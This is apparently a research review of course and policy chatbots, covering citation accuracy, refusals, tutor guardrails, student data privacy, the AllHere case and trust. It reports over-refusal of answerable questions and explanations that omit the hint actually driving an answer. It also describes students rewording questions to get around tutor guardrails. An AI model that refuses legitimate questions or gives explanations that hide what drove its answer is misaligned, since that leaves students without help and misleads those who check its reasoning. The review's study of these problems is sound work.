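Making a chatbot refuse more often can also make it refuse questions it should answer. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, tested several configurations on 90 answerable and ten unanswerable questions. One configuration refused all ten unanswerable questions, but it also refused 18 or 19 of the answerable ones in each run. Another never refused outright and mostly hedged, admitting a gap and then supplying related information. Whether those replies look careful or like bluffing depends on whether a hedge counts as a refusal or an answer.

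JAMN Bot discards passages with a similarity below 0.3 and refuses to answer if none remain. This safeguard never took effect in testing, because the lowest similarity was 0.505 and every search returned six passages. Two of the test questions were covered by a privacy policy that the search missed. Refusing to answer them would have looked proper to the student, even though the answer was in the bot's documents.

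### Citation precision and citation recall

A citation can also fail to support its sentence. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) sets out two measures of this for chatbots that search the web. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claim, and citation recall is the share of claims that have a supporting citation.

Suppose the chatbot answers the question about the statistics exam with five claims and four citations:

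| Claim | Cited source | Does the source support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| You may bring one sheet of notes | Exam handbook, section 4 | Yes |
| The notes must be in your own handwriting | Exam handbook, section 5 | Yes |
| You may bring a calculator | Calculator policy | Yes |
| The exam lasts three hours | Timetable entry for a different exam | No |
| You may bring a dictionary | None | No source to check |

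Three of the four citations support their claims, so precision is 75%. Three of the five claims have support, so recall is 60%. F₁, the harmonic mean of the two, is a common way to combine them. Here it is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or about 0.67.

Developers need both measures because either one alone is easy to improve without helping the student. If the chatbot dropped the faulty timetable citation, precision would rise to 100%, but two claims would still lack support. If it cited every page of the handbook after every sentence, recall might rise while precision fell sharply.

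Sometimes a claim needs two sources together. Suppose a sentence says that students may bring both notes and a calculator, and it cites one page for each. Neither page supports the whole sentence, but both are useful. The 2023 definition therefore counts a partly supporting citation when the cited pages together support the claim and none of them does so alone. *Wyvern* (2026), which describes a system for writing reports with sources, expresses recall as

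recall = (1/*N*) Σ *f*(*c*ᵢ, *R*ᵢ)

where *N* is the number of claims, *R*ᵢ is the set of sources cited for claim *c*ᵢ, and *f* is 1 if those sources together support the claim and 0 otherwise. A separate model decides the value of *f*, so the score inherits that model's mistakes.

In early 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang put 1,450 questions to each of four search chatbots and had people judge the answers and their citations. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). Answers that people found more useful tended to have less accurate citations. The researchers suspected that copying closely from web pages made citations accurate but answers less relevant.

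*DeepTRACE* (2025) audited newer systems, including "deep research" modes that search at length before writing a report, and found citation accuracy of 40% to 80% in those modes. Some systems also listed links that they never cited, which made an answer look better supported than it was.

Neither measure shows whether a claim is true. If the handbook is two years old, a citation can fully support a rule that has since changed. PeteChat's design addresses this with a badge that shows whether staff updated the source within the last 7 days, within 30 days or earlier.

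Evaluations of course chatbots often use looser measures. JAMN Bot's groundedness score covers the whole answer, so it doesn't show which sentence lacks support. *Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)* (2026) evaluates a course tutor with RAGAS, a set of automatic measures that includes "faithfulness", or how well an answer agrees with the retrieved text. Faithfulness is scored without a reference answer, so a reply that closely follows the wrong passage can still score well. *BLADE*, whose tutor shows excerpts and lecture timestamps, left the accuracy of its answers for later research.

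### Confidence, explanations and machine labels

Some developers show the student how confident the system is in an answer. To be useful, this figure should be calibrated, so that about 85 of every 100 answers marked "85% confident" are correct. To check this for a course, the developers would need many course questions with known answers.

CourseChat displays a relevance score, which shows how well a passage matches the question but not how likely the explanation is to be right. PeteChat's developers instructed the model to cite sources where possible and otherwise to say things like "I'm not sure". They report fewer blatant errors in testing after these changes, but the model generates this phrase like any other text and can leave it out of unreliable answers.

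Users interpret a chatbot's stated confidence in different ways. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American users aged 16 to 29 and showed them designs with confidence labels and percentages. Some took a percentage to be the probability that the answer was correct. Others took it to be the proportion of the answer that was accurate, or the proportion that came from the cited source. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer. Several switched between meanings within a single interview. Eight interviews are too few to show how common each reading is, but a chatbot that displays "85% confident" needs to explain what the figure means.

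Another option is a step-by-step explanation. If a tutor shows how it calculated a standard deviation, the student can check each line against the textbook and notice if a square root is missing. This check works however the model reached its answer.

The explanation is much less reliable as an account of what produced the answer. A model writes its reasons the same way it writes everything else, by choosing likely next pieces of text, so they can be plausible without describing how it reached the answer. Suppose a student writes, "I think it's B, but can you check?" The model may choose B because the student suggested it, then write a derivation that ends in B and never mentions the suggestion. This can happen even when the model writes the steps before the answer, since the suggestion can influence the steps too.

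Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. RAGAS instead measures agreement with retrieved text. One way to test faithfulness is to ask a question twice, adding a hint to the prompt the second time. If the answer changes to match the hint, a faithful explanation should mention the hint. When researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, ran this kind of test on two reasoning models in 2025, most of the explanations left the hint out.

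A system can make some decisions outside the language model, so that a log of them records what happened. In the French tutor for dimensional modelling, for example, fixed modules select the teaching approach, though the language model still writes the wording.

A label identifying a chatbot as a machine doesn't show students what its answers are based on. Such labels matter most where people and programs share a screen. JAMN Bot, for example, appears at the top of the messaging tab where students write to their professors, and a student who confused the two might mistake a generated reply for a professor's permission. The section on student data covers the laws that require these labels.

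### Do students open the sources?

Showing sources may achieve little if students never look at them, and many apparently don't. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to put questions to nine general chatbots and judge the accuracy of the answers, without giving them instructions about references. ChatGPT had the highest rates of hovering over references (about 22%) and clicking on them (about 12%). Satisfaction was still mostly above 4 out of 5.

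Accuracy was these students' task, so students might check even less in ordinary use. On the other hand, the questions were on topics like autumn leaves, and a wrong answer had no consequences for anyone. Mouse movements also don't show when a student reads a reference on the screen without pointing at it.

The evidence from an actual course is less direct. In the *BLADE* study, 85 students took three quizzes under remote supervision, with different resources available each time. With both the chatbot and the course materials available, 24 reported using only the chatbot, 18 used both and 11 used only the materials. The other 32 presumably used neither, but the paper's figure gives 48, which would bring the total to 101. Students who used both scored about 15 points lower than those who used only the chatbot, after adjustment for the quiz and the student. Switching between the two may have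 taken time, or struggling students may have been more likely to consult both. The survey asked about course materials in general, so students who read the excerpt beside a reply without opening the textbook may have reported using only the chatbot.

Citations may still be useful if people check them selectively. In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users by Warren and colleagues, 39% said that important subject matter prompted them to double-check. A student might ignore twenty citations about standard deviation but open the one about an exam deadline. However, the survey relies on self-reports, and only 39 of the 1,000 said they never verified answers, which is hard to reconcile with the low click rates.

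Developers can also make checking easier by quoting the supporting sentence beneath the reply, which takes a student less effort to check than a link to a 40-page handbook. The interviewees in the same project said that they might skip sources when in a hurry, and they preferred excerpts that showed which text supported a claim. The undergraduates who tried nine chatbots likewise hovered over sources more than they clicked on them.

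The strongest argument for citations is that they let teachers and support staff find out why an answer was wrong, even if most students don't check them. If a student brings a forbidden sheet of notes to an exam because the chatbot relied on last year's handbook, and its answer cited that handbook, staff can remove it and correct the answer for everyone. Without a citation, they know only that the chatbot was wrong once. This is a reason to keep citations in the log, but not to tell students that an answer is reliable because it has them. A later section covers how sources affect students' trust.

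### When a tutor withholds answers on purpose

Designers of a tutor that gives hints instead of solutions have a reason to limit what it reveals. Li and colleagues explain each of their design decisions for one such tutor, PeteChat. Before adding any safeguards, they collected 284 messages from 31 conversations in late 2025. Of the 142 student messages, 10 asked directly for a solution and 19 tested the tutor's limits. The tutor sometimes gave the full solution.

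In the redesign, instructors mark which assignments are active, and PeteChat compares each question with them. If a question matches, PeteChat withholds the complete solution, gives step-by-step hints and displays a reminder about academic integrity. A student who persists gets an explanation of the underlying concepts or a referral to office hours. For questions about deadlines and course rules, PeteChat shows the relevant passage and the date it was last updated, and advises the student to confirm it on the course site.

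The team's evidence for these choices is the early conversations and four interviews, with two teaching assistants, an interface designer and one of the system's developers. The team reports no results for students, so PeteChat shows how a university might design such a tutor but not whether the design works.

The tutor's decision flow shows the conflict. The tutor cites sources and expresses uncertainty when it answers ordinary questions, but it responds to questions about active assignments with goals, hints and reflection prompts. Another design decision calls for citations in every response. That is awkward when a hint draws on a solution sheet, because the citation would lead the student to the solution.

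Withholding answers also makes a tutor's refusals harder to interpret. JAMN Bot, which handles exam policy, sends the same message whether its misuse filter blocked the question or its search found nothing. If a tutor did the same, a student couldn't tell whether it had no answer or was withholding one. In the first case the student should ask a lecturer, and in the second the student should keep working.

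Students often resist when a chatbot withholds answers. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) used GPT-5 to classify 500 conversations between students and AI systems. By its measure, students ignored guidance in 49.0% of cases, reworded their questions to get around it in 20.8% and asked directly for answers in 18.3%.

In an experiment with 132 programming students, *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (2026) found that 7 of the 30 students whose tutor could see the full problem and answered with guiding questions also used another chatbot, compared with 13 of the other 102. The groups are small, but if a strict tutor leads students to use a general chatbot, they may get full solutions with no course sources.

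A tutor can reduce the conflict by being open about withholding something. For example, it could say that it has the solution but the instructor has asked it not to show the solution before the deadline. It can also cite the lecture that explains the concept without giving the solution, much as the *BLADE* tutor declines to write code but points students to course material.

CourseChat's quizzes delay showing the source so that it doesn't give away the answer. Hints reveal neither the answer nor the supporting excerpt, and the explanation and its source appear once the student has answered. A student who skips the question also sees the explanation, so the design encourages an attempt without requiring one.

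None of this helps much with checking a hint. If a tutor tells a student to recheck a loop condition that is already correct, the student has no solution to compare it with and perhaps no source to open. A beginner may spend an hour on correct code before suspecting that the tutor is wrong.

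## Where student data goes and which rules govern it

Even a well-sourced answer doesn't show a student where their question was sent. Suppose the student from the statistics course types, "Can I take notes into the exam? I have dyslexia and this is my second resit." The message reveals a disability and part of an academic record, and on most systems it will pass through computers owned by several organisations.

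### From the keyboard to the model provider

The chatbot's operator receives the text along with whatever the interface attaches, such as the login, time and course. Some systems also add details from the school's records so that the chatbot can answer questions about grades or attendance. The main risk at this point is that the system handles more data than the question needs. The safeguard is data minimisation, which means using only the personal data a task requires. For example, a program can look up the rule on notes without the student's name or marks. A mention of dyslexia is harder to handle, because exam rules may allow dyslexic students extra aids, and a program that deleted the word could give a worse answer.

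The vendor usually keeps a log of messages and replies so that its engineers can trace faults. It may also use other companies' error-monitoring tools, which can receive copies of the messages. To reduce this risk, the school can require the vendor to name its subcontractors, restrict which employees can read the logs and keep message text out of error reports.

Unless the vendor runs its own model, the message also goes to a model provider. Each prompt normally includes the earlier conversation, so the provider receives the line about dyslexia again whenever the student asks something else. The provider's servers may be in another country, where different authorities can demand access. A contract can require the provider to process the data in a particular region, delete prompts after a short time and not train on them. The Danish audit chatbot doesn't send messages to a provider because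 its model runs on the department's own graphics card.

### After the student has read the answer

Teachers may see the conversation on a dashboard, as a summary or in full. The lecturer who marks the resit could then learn about the student's dyslexia from a message the student did not mean for them. Schools can limit this by giving staff different levels of access, or by showing teachers only class totals.

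The longer an operator keeps chat logs, the more a break-in can expose. Keierleber (2024), in *Whistleblower*, describes a 2022 ransomware attack on the Los Angeles school district that put thousands of students' psychological evaluations on the dark web. Those were not chatbot records, but chatbot logs can hold equally private information. The simplest protection is to have the system delete conversations automatically after a fixed date.

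Companies may also want to use the conversations to improve their products or train new models. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) summarises earlier research reporting that ChatGPT uses people's content for training by default, and that many users don't know they can opt out or don't understand how. A model can memorise parts of its training text and later reproduce them to a stranger. Schools can prohibit training on student conversations in their contracts. Developers who do train on student text can use differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit how much any one person's data affects the model.

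University researchers may later ask for the same transcripts. Students typed their questions to get help and may not want to appear in a study, even if they are quoted anonymously. The usual safeguards are ethics review, separate consent and restricted access, which also limit what researchers can share with one another.

When a student deletes a conversation, it disappears from the screen, but copies may remain in the vendor's logs, in backups and with the model provider. Addae, Rogachova and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children* that user data can also persist in model parameters, caches and the vectors that a system computes from text. Nobody can delete a sentence from a trained model like a row from a table. Researchers are working on "machine unlearning", which tries to cancel the influence of particular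 training data, but keeping the text out of training is far easier.

### Why free text is harder to anonymise than grades

A table of grades has a fixed layout, so a registrar can delete the names, replace student numbers with codes and know what data remain. In small groups, classmates may still recognise the only student who took both Latin and statistics, but an analyst can search the columns for such rare combinations.

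Identifying details can appear anywhere in a chat log. A student may sign off with a first name, mention a sister or paste an email with an address at the bottom. Some messages identify their writer without a name, such as "I'm the only wheelchair user in second-year nursing." Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides (2026), in *ITAS*, note that a question, an error or an admission of not understanding something can be enough to identify a student.

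Software that detects names helps, but a small error rate leaves real people exposed. Suppose a university has a log of 10,000 messages, 200 of which contain a name, and a detector that finds 95% of those:

0.95 × 200 = 190 found, and 200 − 190 = 10 missed

Suppose the log covers 200 students with 50 messages each, and the ten missed names are those of ten different students who signed their messages. Those ten messages are only 0.1% of the log. But if the university has also replaced each login with a code, the code links all of a student's messages to each other. A reader could then put names to ten complete histories, which is 500 messages from 5% of the students. The ten may not be a random selection, because detectors tend to do worse on names that were rare in their training text.

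The detector will also flag some messages that contain no private name. If it flags 1% of the other 9,800 messages, it will mask text in 98 of them, perhaps because it mistook "Bayes" in "Bayes' theorem" for a student's name. Only 190 of the 288 flagged messages, about 66%, would then contain a private name. The developers could make the detector more sensitive to catch the ten messages it missed, but it would then mask more harmless text. This is a nuisance in a research archive, but in a live tutor it can remove words the model needs to understand the question.

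### How the ITAS tutor uses pseudonyms

Pseudonymisation replaces names and identifiers with codes, so re-identifying someone requires extra information. Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides describe ITAS, a system that pseudonymises student data before a language model summarises students' activity for their instructor. Five students in a graduate quantum computing course at Old Dominion University in the United States used ITAS for one semester.

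ITAS records an event whenever a student sends a chat message, runs code or pauses a lecture video. It stores each event in the analytics database under a pseudonym. The information that links pseudonyms to people stays in a separate login system, so someone who breaks into the database still lacks the names.

The instructor can then ask questions such as why students are struggling with a lesson. A fixed program fetches that lesson's events, cuts each chat message to 300 characters, groups the events by pseudonym and adds the lesson's outline. A language model receives this text with the instructor's question and writes an answer. The model can't query the database or reach the login system, so no request can make it look up who is behind a pseudonym. This is safer than giving a model the names and instructing it not to reveal them, because users can often get a model to break its instructions.

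The weak point is the text of the messages. Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides write that the data this model can reach never contained personally identifiable information, but they describe no step that removes names from what students type. If a student writes "Hi, it's Maria", the name would presumably reach the model with the pseudonym. They also did not test whether a student could manipulate the model through a message.

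The pseudonyms protect students from instructors who view the logs, but not from the tutor. The tutor's models, versions of Google's Gemini, receive the student's question and code directly. The university keeps all the data in its own Google Cloud environment under its own data rules.

Pseudonyms also offer little privacy in a class of five, since an instructor who knows the students could probably guess who asked what. Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides acknowledge that separate records for each pseudonym protect students less than class totals would. They consider this acceptable for a small pilot but suggest reconsidering it for a larger deployment.

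### Should teachers read the conversations?

The ITAS pilot gives one good reason to let teachers learn from the logs. When the instructor asked about the second module, the model's response indicated that a cluster of students had stopped watching the lecture at around minute 42. All the module's graded exercises covered material from before minute 44, so the instructor added exercises on the later material. In another case, the model distinguished a student who had used the wrong variable name from one who had used the wrong kind of multiplication, though the gradebook recorded both only as failures.

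EdSurge's *A New Classroom Use for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents the case for reading what students type to an AI tutor, because some of their reasoning now happens there and the teacher no longer sees it. Another argument for access is the duty of care. One computer science student told Hadi Nezhad and colleagues that she types long "brain dumps" to ChatGPT when overwhelmed and has shared fears that she would find hard to tell a close friend. If a 12-year-old typed something similar to a school chatbot and mentioned self-harm, most parents would want an adult to find out.

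Students' candour with chatbots is also an argument against giving instructors access to transcripts. Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides argue that students may ask a program what they would not ask a professor, and that showing named transcripts to instructors could stop them asking. The transcripts would then be a less honest record. Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Education Beyond Learning Outcomes*, similarly warn that students who feel watched avoid experimenting and learning through error. They argue that students should be able to make mistakes without leaving a permanent record.

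Neither paper measured this effect in an educational chatbot. Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides rely on a general observation from qualitative research, that people behave differently in a channel they know others can observe, and say only that it may apply here. An experiment could test it by telling a random half of a class that the lecturer reads the transcripts and comparing the questions each half asks.

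Until someone does that, the purpose of the access seems the best guide to how much a person should see. An instructor who wants to improve a lesson needs patterns, which can come from totals or pseudonymized records. Someone responding to a sign of danger needs the student's name, so a school can let a designated person look it up in that case only. A teacher who grades the conversation needs all of it, but students who expect a grade will probably ask basic questions elsewhere. Schools should tell students which arrangement applies before they type, and should not apply later changes to old conversations.

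### A privacy framework for children's tutors

Children are less able than university students to judge what is safe to type, so a tutor for them needs more built-in protection. Addae and colleagues start from "privacy by design", in which developers plan for privacy from the beginning. Its seven principles include making privacy the default setting, protecting data from collection to disposal, and letting outsiders check an organisation's practices. A service that trains on conversations unless the user opts out violates the principle about defaults.

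The framework combines requirements from EU, US and Canadian privacy law and assigns them to four stages of an application's life:

- **Data collection:** developers decide what the tutor takes in.
- **Model training:** they decide what the model learns from.
- **Operation and monitoring:** the tutor converses with children while the operator watches for problems.
- **Continuous validation:** the operator keeps checking that the protections still work.

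For each stage, Addae and colleagues pair legal principles, such as data minimisation and verifiable consent, with technical and organisational measures from the research literature. They add guidance on designing for children from the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child and the UK's Age-Appropriate Design Code. They warn that a chatbot designed to seem friendly can encourage a child to overshare.

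The framework's illustrative case is a tutor for children under 13. It helps a developer see which duty arises when, but it cannot show that children would disclose less or that parents would understand the notices. The framework also has to cover different laws. For example, EU law gives people a right to have their data erased, while Canada's federal privacy law has no explicit right of this kind. A developer who wants one product for both places would have to build for the stricter rule.

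### What students know and fear about chatbot data

Favero and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of 4,000 university students in 16 countries in which 61% were concerned about data privacy. This figure doesn't measure what students think happens to their messages or whether they know how to protect themselves.

Hadi Nezhad and colleagues asked ten computer science students in the United States those questions before and after the students tried a privacy tool. The team built a copy of ChatGPT's interface and added a panel that appears when a user tries to send a message containing a name, an email or postal address, a phone number, a social security number or a date of birth. The panel lists the details it detected, and the user can replace each one with a label such as "[Phone number]" or a fake value, or make it vaguer. The panel also has links to the settings for memory and model training,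 and answers to common privacy questions. The user can ignore the panel and send the message anyway.

The students completed a survey, then two sessions of realistic tasks such as summarising documents and drafting emails. Only the second session included the panel. The researchers did not tell them the study was about privacy until the end. At least a week after the second session, the students answered the original questions again.

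| What students mentioned, out of 10 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving sensitive information out altogether | 10 | 4 |
| Masking particular details | 3 | 10 |
| – by deleting them or using a placeholder | 2 | 9 |
| – by using fake details | 1 | 7 |
| – by making them vaguer | 0 | 2 |
| Opting out of model training | 2 | 1 |
| Turning off the chatbot's memory | 0 | 2 |
| Worry about what happens to data after sending | 7 | 7 |

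Before the study, the students' main idea for protecting their privacy was to avoid typing anything sensitive, which is little help to someone who needs advice on a contract full of names. Afterwards, all ten knew they could mask sensitive details and still use the chatbot. They learned much less about the settings, although the panel had buttons for these settings. Masking was probably easier to remember because they had done it repeatedly.

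They mostly worried about data handling they couldn't see. Seven were unsure where their data goes, how long companies keep it or whether it trains models, and the same number raised this afterwards. Some also distrusted the companies. One expected providers of free chatbots to make money by selling information, and another thought any user could extract stored details by asking ChatGPT targeted questions. This second belief overstates the danger for ordinary stored chats, but there is a similar, real risk that a model will repeat something it was trained on.

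Ten students who volunteered for a $70 gift card can't represent students in general, and computer science students probably know more about data than most. The study had no comparison group, and every student used the panel in the second session, so practice alone may explain part of the change. The later survey recorded what students could name, not whether they masked anything in their own chats, though seven of the ten said the study had made them think more about privacy or be more cautious. The panel's suggestions cover only what the user types, not personal data that a school's system adds by itself.

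### The collapse of AllHere

A former engineer says this happened in Los Angeles. In March 2024 the Los Angeles Unified School District, the second-largest in the United States, launched "Ed", a chatbot meant to guide students and parents through school life. Its maker, AllHere, was a Boston start-up whose main product had been a text-messaging service to reduce absences. Education Week (2024) put the contract at up to $6 million over five years.

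Within three months the company had run out of money. On 14 June it announced that it had furloughed most of its employees, and its founder and chief executive, Joanna Smith-Griffin, left. The district later said it had switched off the chatbot the same day. In late June, however, a spokesperson was still saying that the district would continue to offer it, Keierleber reports in *L.A. schools probe charges its hyped, now-defunct AI chatbot misused student data* (2024), a follow-up for the education news site The 74. The 74 asked for proof of the shutdown date and received none.

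Chris Whiteley, who had been AllHere's senior director of software engineering until it laid him off in April, had already emailed warnings to the district, its inspector general and state officials. He told Keierleber that nobody replied, and then he took his concerns to the press. He made four main claims:

- The program put students' personal information into every prompt, even when the question didn't need it.
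- It processed data on every child in a household, so a mother with ten children who asked about one child's timetable would trigger processing for all ten.
- It shared prompts with other companies unnecessarily, and these companies logged the data.
- It sent seven out of eight requests to servers abroad, in countries such as Japan, Sweden and Australia.

The claim about foreign servers has the best support. Whiteley gave source code to The 74, which reports that the code shows a Microsoft AI service processing prompts abroad. The site also reports that typing "Hello" to the chatbot produced the student's grades and progress towards graduation. The public evidence about the household data and the outside logs is mainly Whiteley's own account. Some caution is reasonable because he had lost his job at the company and described his time there as abusive, but he had sent his warnings to officials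 before the collapse became public.

The district replied that it had closely reviewed the platform for compliance with privacy law and that AllHere could not store student data outside the United States without written consent, according to EdSurge's *An Education Chatbot Company Collapsed. Where Did the Student Data Go?* (2024). The storage restriction doesn't answer Whiteley's points about where the prompts were processed and who logged them.

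The contract required the chatbot to detect sensitive information and discourage families from typing it. If Whiteley is right, this safeguard addressed the wrong source, because the sensitive data came from the district's own records. A child's grades could have been sent abroad even if the parent followed every instruction on the screen.

The district promised that the same protections would apply to data on the Ed platform whatever happened to AllHere. That was harder to promise for copies in other companies' logs. The inspector general's office interviewed Whiteley on 2 July 2024, the day after The 74 published his claims, and opened an inquiry. According to LA School Report, the superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, also announced a task force to work out what had gone wrong.

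In November 2024, when AllHere was already in liquidation under a court-appointed trustee, federal prosecutors charged Smith-Griffin with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. According to *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, 2024), she told investors that AllHere had earned about $3.7 million in 2020 when it had earned about $11,000, and she obtained nearly $10 million from them. Law360's *USA v. Smith-Griffin* records an April 2025 letter to the court that mentioned talks to resolve the case. In March 2026, *LAUSD Superintendent Carvalho Breaks Silence on FBI Raid of His Home, Office* (Blume, Winton and Mejia, 2026) still reported a plea of not guilty and no verdict. None of the charges concerns student data, so even a conviction would not establish whether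 AllHere mishandled it.

In February 2026 the FBI searched Carvalho's home and office in an investigation connected with AllHere. He denied wrongdoing and resigned on 21 June. Prosecutors had not charged him at that point (Blume, 2026, *Carvalho Resigns as L.A. Unified Superintendent Amid Federal Investigation*). The chatbot had cost the district about $3 million. In September 2026 the district restricted generative AI on all student-issued devices for the 2026–27 school year, a much broader step than switching off one product (Oliveira, *New York and Los Angeles Ban Student-Facing AI (For Now)*).

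A school that wants to avoid a similar failure could ask a vendor to show it the exact, complete prompt its system sends for a simple question such as "Hello". This takes a few minutes and would have directly tested Whiteley's first claim.

### The rules in the United States

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), passed in 1974, applies to schools and universities that receive federal education funding. It gives parents the right to see their child's education records, ask for corrections and control many kinds of disclosure. These rights pass to the student at 18 or on entering higher education. FERPA covers records that relate directly to a student and that the school, or someone acting for it, maintains. A tutoring log that a university keeps under a student's login would probably be covered, but a conversation in the student's personal ChatGPT account would not.

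FERPA allows a school to share records with a vendor without asking for consent if the vendor does work the school would otherwise do itself, handles the records under the school's direct control and uses them only for that work. Students' privacy therefore depends largely on the contract and on whether the school checks that the vendor keeps to it. Families can complain to the Department of Education, which can ultimately withhold funding, but they can't sue under FERPA.

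The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) applies to commercial online services that are directed at children under 13 or knowingly collect their data. According to Addae and colleagues, it mainly requires a service to explain what it collects, obtain verifiable parental consent, collect no more than an activity reasonably needs, and let parents review and delete the data.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces COPPA, amended the rule in 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Services now need separate parental consent before they disclose a child's data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The Commission said disclosing data to train AI is not integral. Services must also have a written retention policy and may not keep children's data indefinitely. These changes affect the logs and training in the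 data path above.

The Commission's guidance has long let a school consent on parents' behalf if the service uses the data only for education. The Commission decided not to include this in its 2025 amendments to the rule, partly to avoid conflict with changes the Department of Education was planning to make to its FERPA regulations.

### The rules in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers students of every age. An organisation needs a legal basis for using personal data, a defined purpose and a limit on how long it keeps the data. Students can ask to see their data and, in many situations, have it corrected or erased. If an online service relies on a child's consent, a parent must authorise that consent when the child is under 16, though member states can lower this age to as low as 13. Pseudonymised logs remain personal data, at least for anyone who can link them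 back to people, so a university that copied the ITAS design in Europe would still have to respect these rights. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR, including relaxing its application to organisations that cannot make that link.

The UK has its own version of the GDPR and, as Addae and colleagues explain, a statutory code on age-appropriate design that regulators can enforce.

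The EU's AI Act adds rules about the systems themselves. It classes some educational uses as high-risk, including AI that decides on admissions, evaluates what students have learned or watches for cheating during tests. Providers of such systems must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. A chatbot that marks exams is high-risk, unlike one that explains the exam rules. A tutor that assesses a student's answers and uses the results to steer what they study next may also be high-risk, because the definition includes evaluation used to steer learning.

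These high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 under the Act as passed in 2024. The Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as education. A school buying a chatbot that grades work should check the current text of the Act for the start date.

A separate EU rule requires providers to design AI systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The rule applies from 2 August 2026, and the Commission's proposal does not change it. The United States has no general federal equivalent, but a few states have narrower laws, such as California's on bots that deceive people to sell something or influence a vote.

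### Where consent at enrolment falls short

Consent is informed when a person knows what they are agreeing to, and free when they can refuse without losing something they need. Consent at enrolment is often neither. A new student accepts a long set of terms, and refusing may mean giving up their place. The university may not have bought its chatbot yet, and even if it has, the vendor can change its model provider a year later. The student in the opening example could not have known on enrolment day which company, in which country, would receive a message about dyslexia.

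Favero and colleagues describe consent as "frequently nominal rather than informed". Research practice has the same weakness, since the 2023 review of language models in education found no explanation of consent in the studies that trained models on students' writing. Terms that bundle different uses cause the most trouble, because a single tick box records the same answer for all of them. A student may be happy for the tutor to process a question, indifferent to product testing and strongly opposed to publication in a research paper.

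Universities can ask for consent separately and closer to the moment of use. A short notice in the chat window could name the companies that receive the message and give the date the log will be deleted. Use of the data for training and research could stay off unless the student turns it on. The privacy panel suggests that students take in information presented this way, at least when they act on it. Students will learn to dismiss notices that appear too often, so universities should save them for choices students can actually make.

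Some uses of student data shouldn't depend on consent. Under the GDPR, a public university will often do better to rely on its public task of teaching as the legal basis, because students can rarely refuse consent freely. It must then justify each use of the data as necessary. In Los Angeles, asking parents for further consent would not have made it necessary to send a child's grades with the word "Hello".

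## How students come to trust a chatbot

Researchers use three different measures to study whether students believe a chatbot's replies, and many papers call all three "trust". Stated trust is what students report in a questionnaire, for example by agreeing that a chatbot's answers are reliable. Willingness to use is whether they expect to use the chatbot, for example to prepare for their next exam. Reliance is what they actually do with an answer.

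Students can trust one source more but rely more on another. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), eight students compared correct and incorrect explanations from human experts and an AI system. They trusted the experts more but relied on them less, because they feared judgement or felt anxious about asking for help. They relied more on the AI because it was easy to reach and let them stay anonymous. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but Gray and Hobbs designed Beacon for students with the same fear.

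Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, report a similar gap among 199 students on a Canadian databases course. The students started out sceptical, rating their trust in chatbots' accuracy at 3.15 out of 7 on average. They answered a hard question alone and then revised their answers with a tutor built on GPT-4, which often gave poor explanations. On average, their marks fell by 0.10 out of 1, while their confidence in their answers rose by 0.94 points on a seven-point scale. Every student had the tutor, so part of the extra confidence may have come from looking at the question again.

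### What acceptance surveys measure

Much of the research on students' attitudes to chatbots uses the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis published in 1989. In this model, people intend to use a technology if they find it useful and easy to use. Almehrzi's *AI Chatbots in Education* reviewed 205 studies from 2019 to 2024 and found that 74 of them used the model. Researchers often add other predictors, such as trust or friends' opinions.

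In a typical study, students complete one questionnaire, once. They rate statements such as "The chatbot helps me learn faster" and "I intend to use the chatbot next term". The researchers combine the ratings into a score for each concept, rescale the scores so that each has a standard deviation of 1, and estimate equations like these:

usefulness = *a* × ease + error

intention = *b* × usefulness + *c* × ease + error

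*a*, *b* and *c* are path coefficients. If *a* is 0.5, *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.2, a student whose score for ease is one standard deviation above average would have a predicted intention 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.45 standard deviations above average, partly because students who find the chatbot easy also tend to find it useful. With these coefficients the model would explain 39% of the variation in intention, which is realistic, since Almehrzi reports that the model usually explains 30% to 40%.

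The direction of the arrows in such a model comes from the theory, and a one-off survey can't confirm it. Students may use a chatbot because they find it useful, but using it all term may lead them to find it useful. Some people also give high ratings throughout a questionnaire, which makes separate concepts look related. Fewer than 8% of the studies in the review followed the same participants for more than one semester.

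A more basic limitation is that the model's final outcome is intention. It has no variable for whether the chatbot's answers were right, so a student who plans to believe everything gets a high score. User satisfaction was the outcome in 29% of the studies and intention in 23%, compared with 19% for learning.

Researchers can add privacy concern as another predictor of students' intention to use a chatbot. A coefficient of −0.15, for instance, would mean that students whose privacy concern is one standard deviation higher report an intention 0.15 standard deviations lower, other things being equal. Yet privacy concern isn't among the six most studied predictors that Almehrzi lists. Data privacy comes up as an ethical concern in 22 of the 205 studies, but the review doesn't estimate how much it reduces use. Even a reliable coefficient would not reveal which students worry but keep using the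 chatbot because they are expected to for their course.

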